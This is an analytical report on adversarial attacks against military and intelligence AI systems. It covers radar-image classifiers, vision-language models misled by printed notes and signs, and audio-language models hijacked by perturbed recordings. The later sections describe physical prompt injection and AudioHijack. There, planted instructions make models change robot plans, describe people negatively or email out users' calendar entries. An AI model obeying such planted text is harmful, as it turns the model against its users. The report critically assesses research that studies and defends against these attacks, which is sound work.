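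An attack that edits a radar image's pixels directly can make changes that a real reflector can't. A real reflector spreads over several pixels in a pattern set by the radar's processing, so an attacker can't use one to brighten a single pixel without changing its neighbors. A reflector also can't brighten a pixel in shadow, because almost no signal arrives there to reflect. Its brightness changes with the viewing angle, so an arrangement of reflectors that works on one pass may be nearly invisible on the next.

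### What MSTAR can and can't show

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratory produced MSTAR in 1995 and 1996. The standard test uses ten types of vehicle, mostly military, with 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing. The radar imaged each vehicle from all sides, so the collection is useful for studying viewing angles.

The test is also easy. Each image is already cropped with the vehicle roughly in the center, so the classifier doesn't have to find it. In the standard version, the training and test images of each type show the same individual vehicle, seen from elevations only 2 degrees apart. A classifier can therefore score above 99 percent by recognizing ten particular vehicles, which is much easier than recognizing T-72s in general.

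Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, warn that the MSTAR images come from two sites, Redstone Arsenal and Eglin Air Force Base, which may skew results. In their selection, three types of armored vehicle come only from Redstone and everything else from Eglin, so a model that recognizes the ground can rule out most of the wrong answers. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) exploits such shortcuts by warping images to disturb the background cues that classifiers use. Some of the high attack success rates on MSTAR may reflect these shortcuts, and a classifier trained on more varied images might resist attacks better.

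### From pixels to simulated reflectors

Researchers began in about 2020 by applying pixel attacks designed for photographs to radar images, and these attacks still work well on image files. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 0.002 cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 90 to 7 percent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about half a step on a 0-to-255 scale. But an opponent would have to break into a government's own radar system to use such an attack on it.

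Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, tried to connect the pixels to physical objects. Their attack, SMGAA, uses a standard model that treats a radar echo as the sum of echoes from a few simple reflecting shapes, or scatterers. Without the terms for a scatterer's length and other properties, the echo at frequency $f$ and viewing angle $\phi$ is

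$$E(f,\phi) = \sum_{i} A_i \, e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x_i\cos\phi + y_i\sin\phi)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the strength of scatterer $i$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are its position, and the exponent gives the timing of its echo. Software turns $E$ into an image $I(\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ stands for all the scatterers' properties. The attack then looks for the properties that most increase the classifier's loss on the vehicle's true type $y$:

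$$\max_{\Theta} \; J\big(x + I(\Theta),\, y\big)$$

The attack computes the gradient through the imaging calculation and uses it to adjust the scatterers' properties instead of individual pixels. This leaves the attacker far less freedom. The full model has seven numbers per scatterer, so three scatterers give the attacker 21 numbers to adjust, compared with 7,744 pixels in an 88-by-88 image.

SMGAA was still very effective in simulation. Peng and colleagues tested it on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight of their classifiers had labeled correctly. On average, one simulated scatterer caused a wrong label 53.7 percent of the time, two did so 77.1 percent and three 87.2 percent. When they tested the three-scatterer images on classifiers other than the one attacked, the average fell to 25.7 percent.

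They also processed the altered images before classification. The table compares SMGAA using one scatterer with two pixel attacks whose perturbations were similar in overall size: projected gradient descent and SVA, an earlier attack by the same group.

| Processing | SMGAA | Projected gradient descent | SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.4% | 80.0% |
| Added noise | 53.7% | 30.2% | 79.5% |
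| Gaussian filter | 43.0% | 5.7% | 77.0% |
| Median filter | 40.1% | 3.1% | 69.2% |

Peng and colleagues present SMGAA as more robust to processing than existing attacks, but SVA did better in every row of the table. SVA smoothed its changes and concentrated them in one part of the image, while projected gradient descent spread changes of less than one step over the whole image. Whether an attack survives filtering therefore seems to depend on how smooth and strong its changes are, so survival is weak evidence that anyone could produce those changes with a real object.

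SMGAA has other problems as a guide to physical attacks. It can place scatterers in radar shadow, where real ones would return almost no signal. It also adds the scatterer's brightness to the vehicle's, although real echoes can partly cancel. Peng and colleagues argue that adding images is equivalent to adding signals, but this is true only of the full radar data, before software discards the timing information and keeps only brightness.

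In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, a team that includes US Army researchers (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the shadow problem by requiring every scatterer to be on the vehicle. They report that their attack succeeds much more often than SMGAA under this rule. The comparison favors their method because they deleted any SMGAA scatterers that broke the rule without adjusting the rest of the attack. They simulated the scatterers and considered only stationary vehicles seen from fixed directions.

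Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, call such attacks "pseudo physics" because they start from a single finished image. Their own attack changes how strongly each part of a three-dimensional vehicle model reflects radar, then simulates the echoes and builds a new image from them. They report that it beat pixel attacks by over 30 percent on one common kind of classifier and over 13 percent on another. Their method accounts for more of the imaging process, but it also simulates the vehicle and may choose surface properties that no real coating has.

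### Holding up from many directions

Most of these attacks assumed that the attacker knew where the radar would be. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, dropped that assumption in work supported by the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Their attack, also called SAIPAS, looks for one arrangement of corner reflectors that misleads a classifier on average over $N$ viewing directions:

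$$\max_{\Theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J\big(x_n + r_n(\Theta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is a real MSTAR image of the vehicle from direction $n$, and $r_n(\Theta)$ is a simulated image of the reflectors from the same direction. This is expectation over transformation, with radar viewpoints as the transformations. To calculate $r_n$, the researchers modeled how a pulse bounces inside each reflector and then applied the processing steps of a typical SAR system.

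The main target was AConvNet, a small classifier designed for SAR that was 99.6 percent accurate on unaltered images. The attacker had full access to it. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label to an image it had previously labeled correctly.

| What the attacker knew or did | AConvNet fooled |
|---|---|
| Knew the exact viewing direction | Up to 99.2% |
| Didn't know it, optimized four reflectors | 69.1% |
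| Didn't know it, optimized with views 90 degrees apart | 37.0% |
| Didn't know it, arranged four reflectors at random | 7.4% |

The most useful comparison is the random arrangement, which covered the same directions as the optimized one but rarely fooled the classifier. The attack therefore does more than clutter the image with bright points. The 99.2 percent figure is less meaningful because the researchers tested the attack on the same image they used to make it. Earlier attacks mostly used that easier setting.

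Adding more reflectors raised the success rate to 82.2 percent. The rate also depended heavily on the search method. In an early comparison that gave each method the same amount of computation, success rates ranged from 35 to 64 percent, so a better search might find stronger attacks.

Reflectors optimized for AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older general-purpose classifier, 76.9 percent of the time. Attacks were less successful with other combinations of surrogate and target, and all the classifiers were trained on MSTAR, which probably helped the attacks transfer. Some of the errors may matter little to an analyst, since MSTAR includes two similar armored personnel carriers and two similar tanks, and mistaking one vehicle for the other in either pair counts as a successful attack.

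Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation ignores echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and that it lets the radar receive echoes from reflectors the vehicle would block. MSTAR doesn't record absolute signal strength, so they had to choose how bright the reflectors were relative to the vehicles, and a different choice could change every result. The attacker has to know the radar's technical specifications and position the reflectors precisely. Reflectors at the calculated positions might obstruct the vehicle's moving parts or sensors, and the attacker may have to realign them if the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings.

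### The gap between simulated and measured radar

Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on SAR, and that the literature contains no validated test from an aircraft. They revised the paper around October 2026, so the claim is recent, though classified tests could exist. The MSTAR images were collected in the field, but they show vehicles without adversarial reflectors. Laboratory measurements support the method behind the SAIPAS reflector simulation. There seems to be no radar image of a real vehicle together with the optimized reflectors.

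The gap between synthetic and measured radar images can also hurt an attacker who has to train a surrogate. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, point out that a military would not share its radar images or its classifier. They therefore assume an attacker who has only computer-generated radar images of its own vehicles. They used the SAMPLE dataset, which pairs measured SAR images with synthetic ones of the same targets, and trained the surrogate only on the synthetic images. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the best average success rate against 11 classifiers was about 40 percent, compared with about 80 percent when the attacker had measured data.

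Forty percent is still a lot for an attacker who has never had an image from the opponent's radar. But this experiment altered pixels directly, so it covers only part of the gap and doesn't show how much the 69.1 percent for SAIPAS would fall with real reflectors. The attacker has the advantage of owning the vehicles and could image them with its own radar, which would help most if that radar resembled the opponent's. The specifications of a commercial radar satellite are probably much easier to obtain than those of a military aircraft.

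### Testing RAND's case against reflectors

In 2022, RAND reached a skeptical conclusion about radar attacks, based partly on its own test. Zhang and colleagues used vehicle images from the MSTAR dataset that another developer had pasted into larger radar scenes. They trained a detector to find each vehicle and name its type, and scored it by mean average precision, which depends on both accurate boxes and correct names. Adding simulated corner reflectors to the vehicles lowered the score from 57 to 32 percent, but scattering reflectors at random through the scene had no effect. After they retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56 percent.

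They concluded that reflectors are a poor tactic, since the defender can simply update the model. But the retraining faced an easy test. The main experiment used the same simple reflector placement on every vehicle, without optimizing it against the detector, so the retrained detector had to cope only with a change it had already learned. (The simulation also assumed a higher radar frequency than MSTAR's, which makes the numbers less exact.)

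The SMGAA study offers a harder test. It compares three versions of AConvNet, one trained in the usual way, one trained on images with adversarial scatterers, and one trained on images altered by projected gradient descent. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Attack | Usual training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
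| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on scatterers helped a great deal, but the classifier still got more than half the images wrong against three scatterers. RAND's nearly complete recovery therefore looks like a best case. Training on pixel attacks gave almost no protection against scatterers, and training on scatterers made the pixel attack more effective. Yet some recent defense work still tests only against pixel attacks. *ARMOR*, for example, defines robustness as accuracy under projected gradient descent, so a high score is weak evidence that a classifier would resist reflectors.

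Zhang and colleagues also argue that reflectors attract attention. Ordinary software can find bright spots in a radar image, and an unexplained one might lead the defender to send a camera or ask a person to look. This objection is strong if the attacker wants to hide a vehicle in an empty desert, but weaker if the attacker wants a tank to pass for a truck, because the defender already expects bright points on a vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues add that people find SAR images hard to read, so an attack doesn't have to look as natural. Neither team showed altered images to radar analysts, so it is unknown how often analysts would notice the reflectors.

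RAND also argues that an opponent with a suitable transmitter can deceive people as well as software. Such a jammer records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies, which can add noise or false objects anywhere in the scene. An opponent who can do this has little reason to use adversarial reflectors. But RAND also says that the jammer must track the radar very accurately. Reflectors need no power and emit no signals that could be traced, and SAIPAS does not require knowledge of the radar's direction. Reflectors might therefore suit an opponent who lacks a good jammer, although a cheap decoy might also work.

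The later studies do not refute RAND's main conclusion, which was about hiding objects. SMGAA and SAIPAS attacked classifiers that assign a cropped image of a vehicle to one of ten types and have no output for "no vehicle". Of these tests, only RAND's required a model to find the vehicle first, and it didn't fully optimize the reflectors. The later work does weaken RAND's broader claim that AI adds no new vulnerability to SAR that an opponent would exploit. The difference between 69.1 and 7.4 percent shows that a classifier can have a weakness that random reflectors rarely trigger, at least in simulation. It is still unclear whether an opponent could use it in the field, particularly if the defender also checks the site with an ordinary camera.

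### Multimodal models that read radar

General-purpose VLMs can read SAR images poorly even without an attack. In *SARLANG-1M* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 described a radar image as a night scene and called its storage tanks "bright lights". After further training on captioned radar images, it recognized the scene as infrastructure. *SARVLM* (2025) describes a model built for SAR from over a million image-text pairs.

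The work by Ramirez and colleagues is the closest to military use. They fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, on MSTAR and report 98 percent accuracy at identifying detailed features of the targets. That figure has the same limits as other MSTAR results, including that the data come from just two collection sites.

All the attacks above targeted classifiers or, in RAND's case, a detector. None of the studies attacked a multimodal model reading SAR, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. If such a model uses a public vision encoder unchanged, an attack on that encoder would probably work on image files, as it does with ordinary photographs. The effect of reflectors is harder to predict.

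In Ramirez and colleagues' data, each vehicle type has one fixed caption, such as "a wheeled general-purpose truck" for the ZIL-131. If reflectors made the model mistake a howitzer for that truck, it would probably also describe the vehicle as wheeled, although the howitzer runs on tracks. The consistent details would make the wrong answer more convincing, even though they all came from a single mistake.

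## Written text, decoys and other deceptions that need no gradients

A handwritten word can mislead a model that reads the text in a scene. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients or a long search, as they would to optimize a patch or an arrangement of reflectors.

### When a label outweighs the object

In March 2021, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reported that CLIP responds to a thing and to its written name in much the same way. One unit ("neuron") inside the model responded to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. In the best-known example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as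 an iPod. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that they require "no more technology than pen and paper".

The likely cause is CLIP's training on captioned pictures, since captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop front. Reading those words helps to find the right caption. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending against typographic attacks, cites earlier research that traced them to written and visual concepts being entangled in CLIP's encoder. As a rough picture, the embedding of the labeled apple is a mixture:

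$$v(x) \approx a\,u_{\text{apple}} + b\,u_{\text{iPod}}$$

Here $u_{\text{apple}}$ and $u_{\text{iPod}}$ are the directions that CLIP associates with the two captions. The value of $a$ depends on how strongly the encoder responds to the fruit, and $b$ on how strongly it responds to the note. If the two directions are unrelated, CLIP picks "iPod" whenever $b$ is larger than $a$.

The test exaggerates the error somewhat, because CLIP had to choose from a list that presumably didn't include "an apple with a note on it". A vision-language model that writes its own description can mention both the apple and the note. Still, *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a collection of real photographs with misleading words in them, on which 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26 percent in accuracy. Words added by software had nearly the same effect as handwritten ones, so digital tests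 predict the effect of physical attacks better for written words than for adversarial patches.

A false label, such as the word "ambulance" on a military truck, is false evidence about the truck and can mislead a bare encoder like CLIP. Prompt injection, by contrast, uses a written instruction, such as a sign telling the model to report an empty road. The instruction provides no evidence about the scene, and it works only if a language model treats text in the picture as a command from its user.

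### Instructions printed in the scene

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, from January 2026, assumes an attacker who knows little more than the name of the model or system, can't query the deployed system, and doesn't know what its users will ask. The researchers had a language model write candidate instructions, then used an open vision-language model to find which were easiest to read in cluttered pictures.

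The first tests covered ten models in a simulated city and simulated buildings, on three tasks: answering questions, planning a job and navigating. The attack succeeded 88 to 98 percent of the time on GPT-4o but only 16 to 35 percent on Claude 3.5 Haiku, perhaps because Haiku was worse at reading text in images. Six of the models then navigated for a small ground vehicle with a camera, and the attack succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time.

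An attack counted as a success if the target word appeared in the model's output. By that rule, a model that quoted the sign while rejecting it would count as misled. This flaw matters less for navigation, where the model had to choose from a short list of actions.

The researchers also varied the conditions of the vehicle test and asked ten volunteers to rate the legibility of the text in the images from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates averaged over the six models.

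| Condition | Attack success | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 meter away | 93.2% | 5 |
| 3 meters | 76.5% | 4 |
| 4 meters | 59.7% | 3 |
| 5 meters | 23.0% | 2 |
| Seen from 45 degrees to the side | 70.5% | 4 |
| Seen from 60 degrees to the side | 14.7% | 3 |
| Heavy motion blur | 41.2% | 2 |

The paper reports that success fell sharply at a viewing angle of 60 degrees, to between 3 and 31 percent depending on the model, though it calls the attack highly robust to viewing angle. People found the text about as legible from that angle as from 4 meters away, yet the attack worked about four times as often at 4 meters. Slanted text seems to be harder for these models than for people.

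All ten models are now old. Two studies from the summer of 2026 used some newer ones, and both found lower success rates.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, placed printed instructions in indoor scenes and photographed them with Meta smart glasses, producing more than 200 images. They gave the images to 12 models with six tasks, such as saying which way the exit was or whether the path ahead was safe. These are the success rates for five of the models:

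| Model | 1 meter | 2.5 meters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o's 26 percent at 1 meter is far below its 93 percent in the vehicle test. Stricter scoring probably explains part of the gap. In the exit task, for example, a wrong direction didn't count if the model's answer cited the sign as its source. The tasks and the wording of the signs also differed.

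Success varied greatly by task. Gemini 3 Flash never followed written instructions on a sign to call a dangerous path safe, but 92 percent of the time it followed instructions to describe a person negatively. Each of these rates seems to come from only about 26 photographs.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, compared different kinds of text. They photographed a table where a robot arm had to sort fruit and vegetables into colored baskets, put one of 20 notes in the scene, and asked three models to plan the arm's next move. The notes succeeded 27.0 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent on Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never caused an error.

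The averages hide large differences between notes. Notes that claimed to come from the operator, the control system or a safety procedure worked between 57 and 80 percent of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had worded the task. Notes that proposed a new sorting rule never worked when the user had simply named a basket. When the user had given a more detailed command that stated a sorting rule, the attacker had something to rewrite, and these notes worked 20 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 38 percent on Gemini.

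Plain labels, such as one marking a common drop zone, never worked. This doesn't contradict the apple result, because these labels described places rather than misidentifying objects. The experiment is also smaller than its 5,670 trials suggest. The researchers repeated every combination of note, layout and command ten times at settings meant to make the models' answers repeatable, so there were only 180 different attacks per model.

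Qwen3-VL-32B was the most resistant model in the robot test, but the larger Qwen3-VL-235B was the most vulnerable at 1 meter in the smart-glasses test. A model's rank in one of these tests is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in another. None of the three studies included models as recent as the versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 that researchers have misled with perturbations.

### Why text survives, and why people can see it

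Letters have broad, high-contrast strokes. Black ink and white paper can differ by 200 of the 255 brightness steps, so they still differ by 100 after haze halves the contrast. Broad strokes also survive JPEG compression better than fine noise does. An attack that uses text doesn't depend on one model's weights. Developers already work to make their models read signs from many distances and in many fonts, so the attacker doesn't need expectation over transformation, as someone making an adversarial patch does.

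Text still has to cover enough pixels for a model to read it. In the simulated city, most of the models tested almost never followed an instruction when the object carrying it filled only 3 percent of the picture. Suppose a model needs letters 10 pixels high. In a satellite image at 0.3 meters per pixel, each letter would have to be 3 meters high, or about 9 meters if software shrank the tile from 1,024 to 336 pixels wide. Letters that size could fit on a roof or a runway but not on a truck. None of these studies tested text in overhead images, so the results apply mainly to street-level photographs, ground robots and supplied files.

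People can usually read any text that a model can, and anyone who saw a command to an AI system in a picture would probably be suspicious. But Li and colleagues used Chinese and German text that the wearer of the glasses might not understand, and ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Their main results don't give separate success rates for these methods. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, switching from English to Chinese lowered the success rate from 95 to 88 percent on GPT-4o and from 98 to 19 percent on GPT-4 Turbo. A false label on a vehicle can also look innocent, since vehicles normally have writing on them.

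When a model follows an instruction written on a piece of paper, its stated reasoning can reveal this to a reader. Samarakoon and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for references to the note and found one in 99.9 percent of the 1,105 successful attacks. A perturbation that corrupts the embedding leaves no such reference in the reasoning.

When Samarakoon and colleagues used software to find and cover all writing in a picture before the model received it, no attack succeeded. Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene cut the attack success rate to 0.3 percent on Gemini but only to 6.7 percent on GPT-4o. For intelligence work, though, covering all text would also remove tail numbers, unit markings and road signs, which may be the most useful details in the picture. As a compromise, Li and colleagues had a language model score each piece of text and software blur only what looked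 like an instruction. On three tasks where Qwen3-VL-235B had followed the sign every time, this cut the success rate to between 12 and 15 percent. The filter would probably miss a false label such as "ambulance", because it is not an instruction.

### Tires on bombers and Marines in boxes

Opponents can also change how an object looks without adding text. Satellite images from August 2023 show car tires covering the wings and part of the fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested at the time that the tires might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored image, but said nobody knew how well this worked. Others thought the tires might offer some physical protection against drones.

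A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that the US military had confirmed its explanation. The evidence is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, but the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), supports a weaker claim. Moore called tires on wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize a plane. In that passage Moore didn't mention Russia, missile seekers or any case in which the tires had saved an aircraft. The remark is good evidence that tires can confuse detectors, but not of why Russia used them or whether they worked.

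Moore's larger point was that if retraining a model takes six months, the opponent can replace the tires with something else the next day and the model fails again. At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS cited a colleague who studies the war in Ukraine and says Russian tactics change every week. Moore wanted users to be able to label new images and retrain models themselves, and Central Command was about to try five companies' tools for this. A VLM might allow a quicker response, because an analyst could ask about aircraft with objects on their wings without retraining anything, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

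The second case comes from DARPA's Squad X program, which was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described the test to Paul Scharre for *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes the account. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree.

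This is a participant's recollection of one informal test, without a control group or a published error rate. But the explanation is convincing. The system was trained on people walking, so a somersaulting person was unlike anything in its training data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do by 2023. A current VLM's training data would include pictures of boxes, trees and somersaults, and the model might well describe a moving box as suspicious.

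These tricks differ in how they affect people. Camouflage tries to deny information to everyone. A decoy gives everyone false information, and a model that reports an aircraft after seeing a good copy of one has read the image correctly, so training it to resist perturbations wouldn't help. The tires and the somersaults exploited gaps in what a detector had learned and would hardly fool a person. (Root remembered hearing the Marines under the box giggling.)

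### Whether ordinary deception is cheaper

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that attackers who want to hide objects often have cheaper, more practical and more effective options than adversarial attacks. This is plausible for physical objects, because an adversarial patch requires a suitable surrogate model, knowledge of the sensor and a print large enough for the camera to record. Tires require none of these, and they keep working when the opponent switches to another supplier's model.

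However, RAND's direct evidence is narrower than the conclusion. Its one head-to-head comparison was in audio, where crude changes such as added static disrupted speaker identification more than an optimized attack did. For images, the team tested patches but not nets, tarps or paint, and it explicitly left decoys for later work. It also didn't estimate the cost of the alternatives, and good decoys may be expensive. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in remarks quoted by The War Zone that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough, because advanced algorithms will discount it unless it also imitates a real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity.

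The main reply to RAND is that an optimized attack can fool the machine without making people suspicious. An analyst who sees a tarp in a field knows that someone is hiding something, but a photograph with a faint perturbation looks ordinary. Zhang and colleagues make part of this argument themselves, noting that a decoy produces false detections the defender can collect and train on, while an attack that hides an object is designed to go unnoticed. They expect a defender who notices such an attack to update the software within hours, but Moore's complaint about slow updates suggests that this was optimistic.

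How much this invisibility helps the attacker depends on how closely people look at the picture. If software discards an image and nobody opens it, tires work as well as a perturbation. The perturbation fails if an analyst studies every image closely, because the aircraft is still in plain view. Invisibility matters most when an analyst glances at the picture but relies on the model's description, or goes back to the file later to find out what went wrong. It also matters when the attacker needs some people to understand the true content, as in RAND's altered recording, which a listener would still hear as a plan to retreat.

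An attacker who supplies a file directly doesn't have to print anything or guess the camera's position, and an encoder-only attack takes little computing time. Putting a false caption on an old photograph takes even less effort, but the caption also has to deceive the analyst, who may recognize the photograph or find the original.

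## Attacks on speech and audio analysis

Intelligence services collect far more speech than their linguists can listen to, so software transcribes recordings, identifies the speakers and searches for keywords. Zhang and colleagues at RAND note that such software can process hundreds or thousands of streams at once. An attacker who triggers errors in this software could keep a conversation from reaching a linguist or put a false sentence into the transcript.

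### How models process speech

For speech recognition, a microphone usually measures air pressure 16,000 times a second, producing a list of numbers called a waveform. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman et al., 2019) describes three steps that most transcription systems share. The software first filters out noise and high frequencies, since most speech lies between 300 and 3,000 hertz. It then cuts the waveform into short, overlapping frames and calculates how much energy each frame has at each frequency. Finally, a model turns the frames into letters, sounds or words. Speaker identification works in much the same way, but the model outputs one speaker's identity.

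Audio-language models answer questions about a recording. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that older systems transcribed speech and gave the text to a language model, while newer ones process the sound directly. Most of the 13 models in the study pass embeddings from an audio encoder to the language model, much as a vision-language model does with an image. The rest convert some or all of the sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many of these models also accept spoken instructions, so a model may mistake something in a recording for an instruction.

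### How a waveform attack differs from an image attack

An attacker can calculate a gradient for each number in a waveform, as for each pixel in an image. A four-second clip has 64,000 numbers, fewer than half as many as a 224-by-224-pixel color image.

Timing matters more than in an image. A transcription model such as Meta's Wav2Vec assigns a letter or a blank to each short window of audio, and the same sentence can be spread over the windows in many ways. The probability of a target sentence $t$ is the sum over the set $A(t)$ of all these alignments:

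$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in A(t)} \prod_k p(\pi_k \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the letter or blank that alignment $\pi$ assigns to window $k$. The attacker can use whichever alignment is easiest to produce, but the recording must be long enough for the sentence. If the model receives the clip slightly earlier or later than the attacker planned, the windows cut it in different places. Attackers can prepare for this by shifting the clip at random during optimization.

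Limiting every number in the waveform equally, as epsilon does for pixels, is a poor way to keep a perturbation inaudible. People notice a faint hiss in silence but not under a loud voice, because loud sounds mask quieter ones at nearby frequencies. An attacker can estimate the masking threshold $M$ for each moment and frequency, and penalize any part of the perturbation that exceeds it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(t \mid x+\delta) + \lambda\,\lVert \max(F(\delta)-M,\,0) \rVert$$

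$F(\delta)$ is the strength of the perturbation at each moment and frequency, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to concealment.

An attacker can make an audio-language model output a chosen sentence by using the same loss as for a vision-language model. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used this loss in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* to make short bursts of noise that caused Qwen2-Audio to output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X". When supplied as files, the clips worked in all ten attempts for each of three phrases, even when they lasted two seconds and stayed within 1 percent of the maximum amplitude. The researchers had the model's weights. The clips also contained no speech, which probably made the task easier than changing what a real speaker seems to say.

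### RAND's comparison with ordinary distortion

Zhang and colleagues at RAND altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward". They used an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018, and they could hear no difference between the original and altered clips. They had the transcription model's weights and needed about a minute of computing for each second of audio. They found that the attack could succeed every time with that much computing.

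They then tested a speaker-identification model on Mandarin recordings of 100 people, comparing the optimized attack with three simple distortions.

| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimized perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Zhang and colleagues present this as the best case for the attacker, but they optimized the perturbation against a transcription model, not the speaker-identification model. They also cite FAKEBOB, an attack designed to target speaker-recognition systems. It succeeded 34 to 68 percent of the time when transferred to other models and 70 to 100 percent when played through the air.

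The sampling-rate result is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that lowering the rate by just 10 percent significantly reduced accuracy, although people couldn't hear the difference. Such a small reduction should remove only the highest frequencies. The software may have treated the samples as if they still had the original rate, which would have changed the speed and pitch of every voice. If so, a defender could fix the problem by reading the rate correctly. RAND suggests a similar remedy, converting all recordings to one low rate before analysis.

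One clear advantage of the optimized attack was that its recordings were much harder to distinguish from the originals in a simple statistical analysis. Recordings with static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate formed separate groups in that analysis, so a defender could flag them automatically and send them to a linguist.

### Recordings supplied as files

Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack is the most extensive test of recordings supplied as files. It alters a recording so that an audio-language model gives the attacker's chosen response whatever the user asks. The researchers optimized each recording with many user instructions and pushed the model's attention toward the altered audio. They also shaped the perturbation to resemble natural echo instead of adding noise.

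The researchers had the weights of all 13 models and tested the recordings with instructions they had not used in the optimization. Average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 percent across six kinds of misbehavior, including refusing a request, stating false information and misusing tools to email out the user's calendar entries. SpeechGPT was much more resistant than the other models, with success rates of 15 to 42 percent. It represents all sound with a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, which leaves the attacker less room for fine adjustments.

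In long recordings, the attack altered only a 15-second segment. It succeeded 97 percent of the time in a one-minute recording, 76 percent in a five-minute one and 58 percent in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89 percent. An opponent may therefore not have to alter a whole meeting to mislead a model about it. However, this test used only Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and the attack had the relatively simple goal of stopping the model from using the audio at all.

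AudioHijack also worked on commercial voice models accessed through the companies' programming interfaces. Depending on the misbehavior, it succeeded 53 to 98 percent of the time on a Microsoft model and 52 to 97 percent on a small model from Mistral, a French AI company. The researchers made the recordings on open versions of these models and sent only those that worked there, so this was close to a white-box attack. The rate was 14 to 65 percent on a larger Mistral model with the same audio encoder but a different language model. It was lowest when the model had to output an exact web link, which fits the finding from image attacks that exact wording is hard to produce without the target's weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between model families is still weak.

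The paper calls the attack imperceptible but doesn't test it on human listeners. Its software measures of sound quality compare each altered recording with a copy that already had ordinary echo, so the scores don't measure the effect of adding echo. An analyst would rarely have the original for comparison, though, and many genuine recordings have some echo.

Compression can weaken a perturbation in a recording, as it can in a picture. It discards sounds that people are unlikely to notice, which may include a faint perturbation. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) reports that compression, resampling, filtering and added noise can interfere with its attack on speech models, but warns that an attacker could account for such processing when optimizing the attack.

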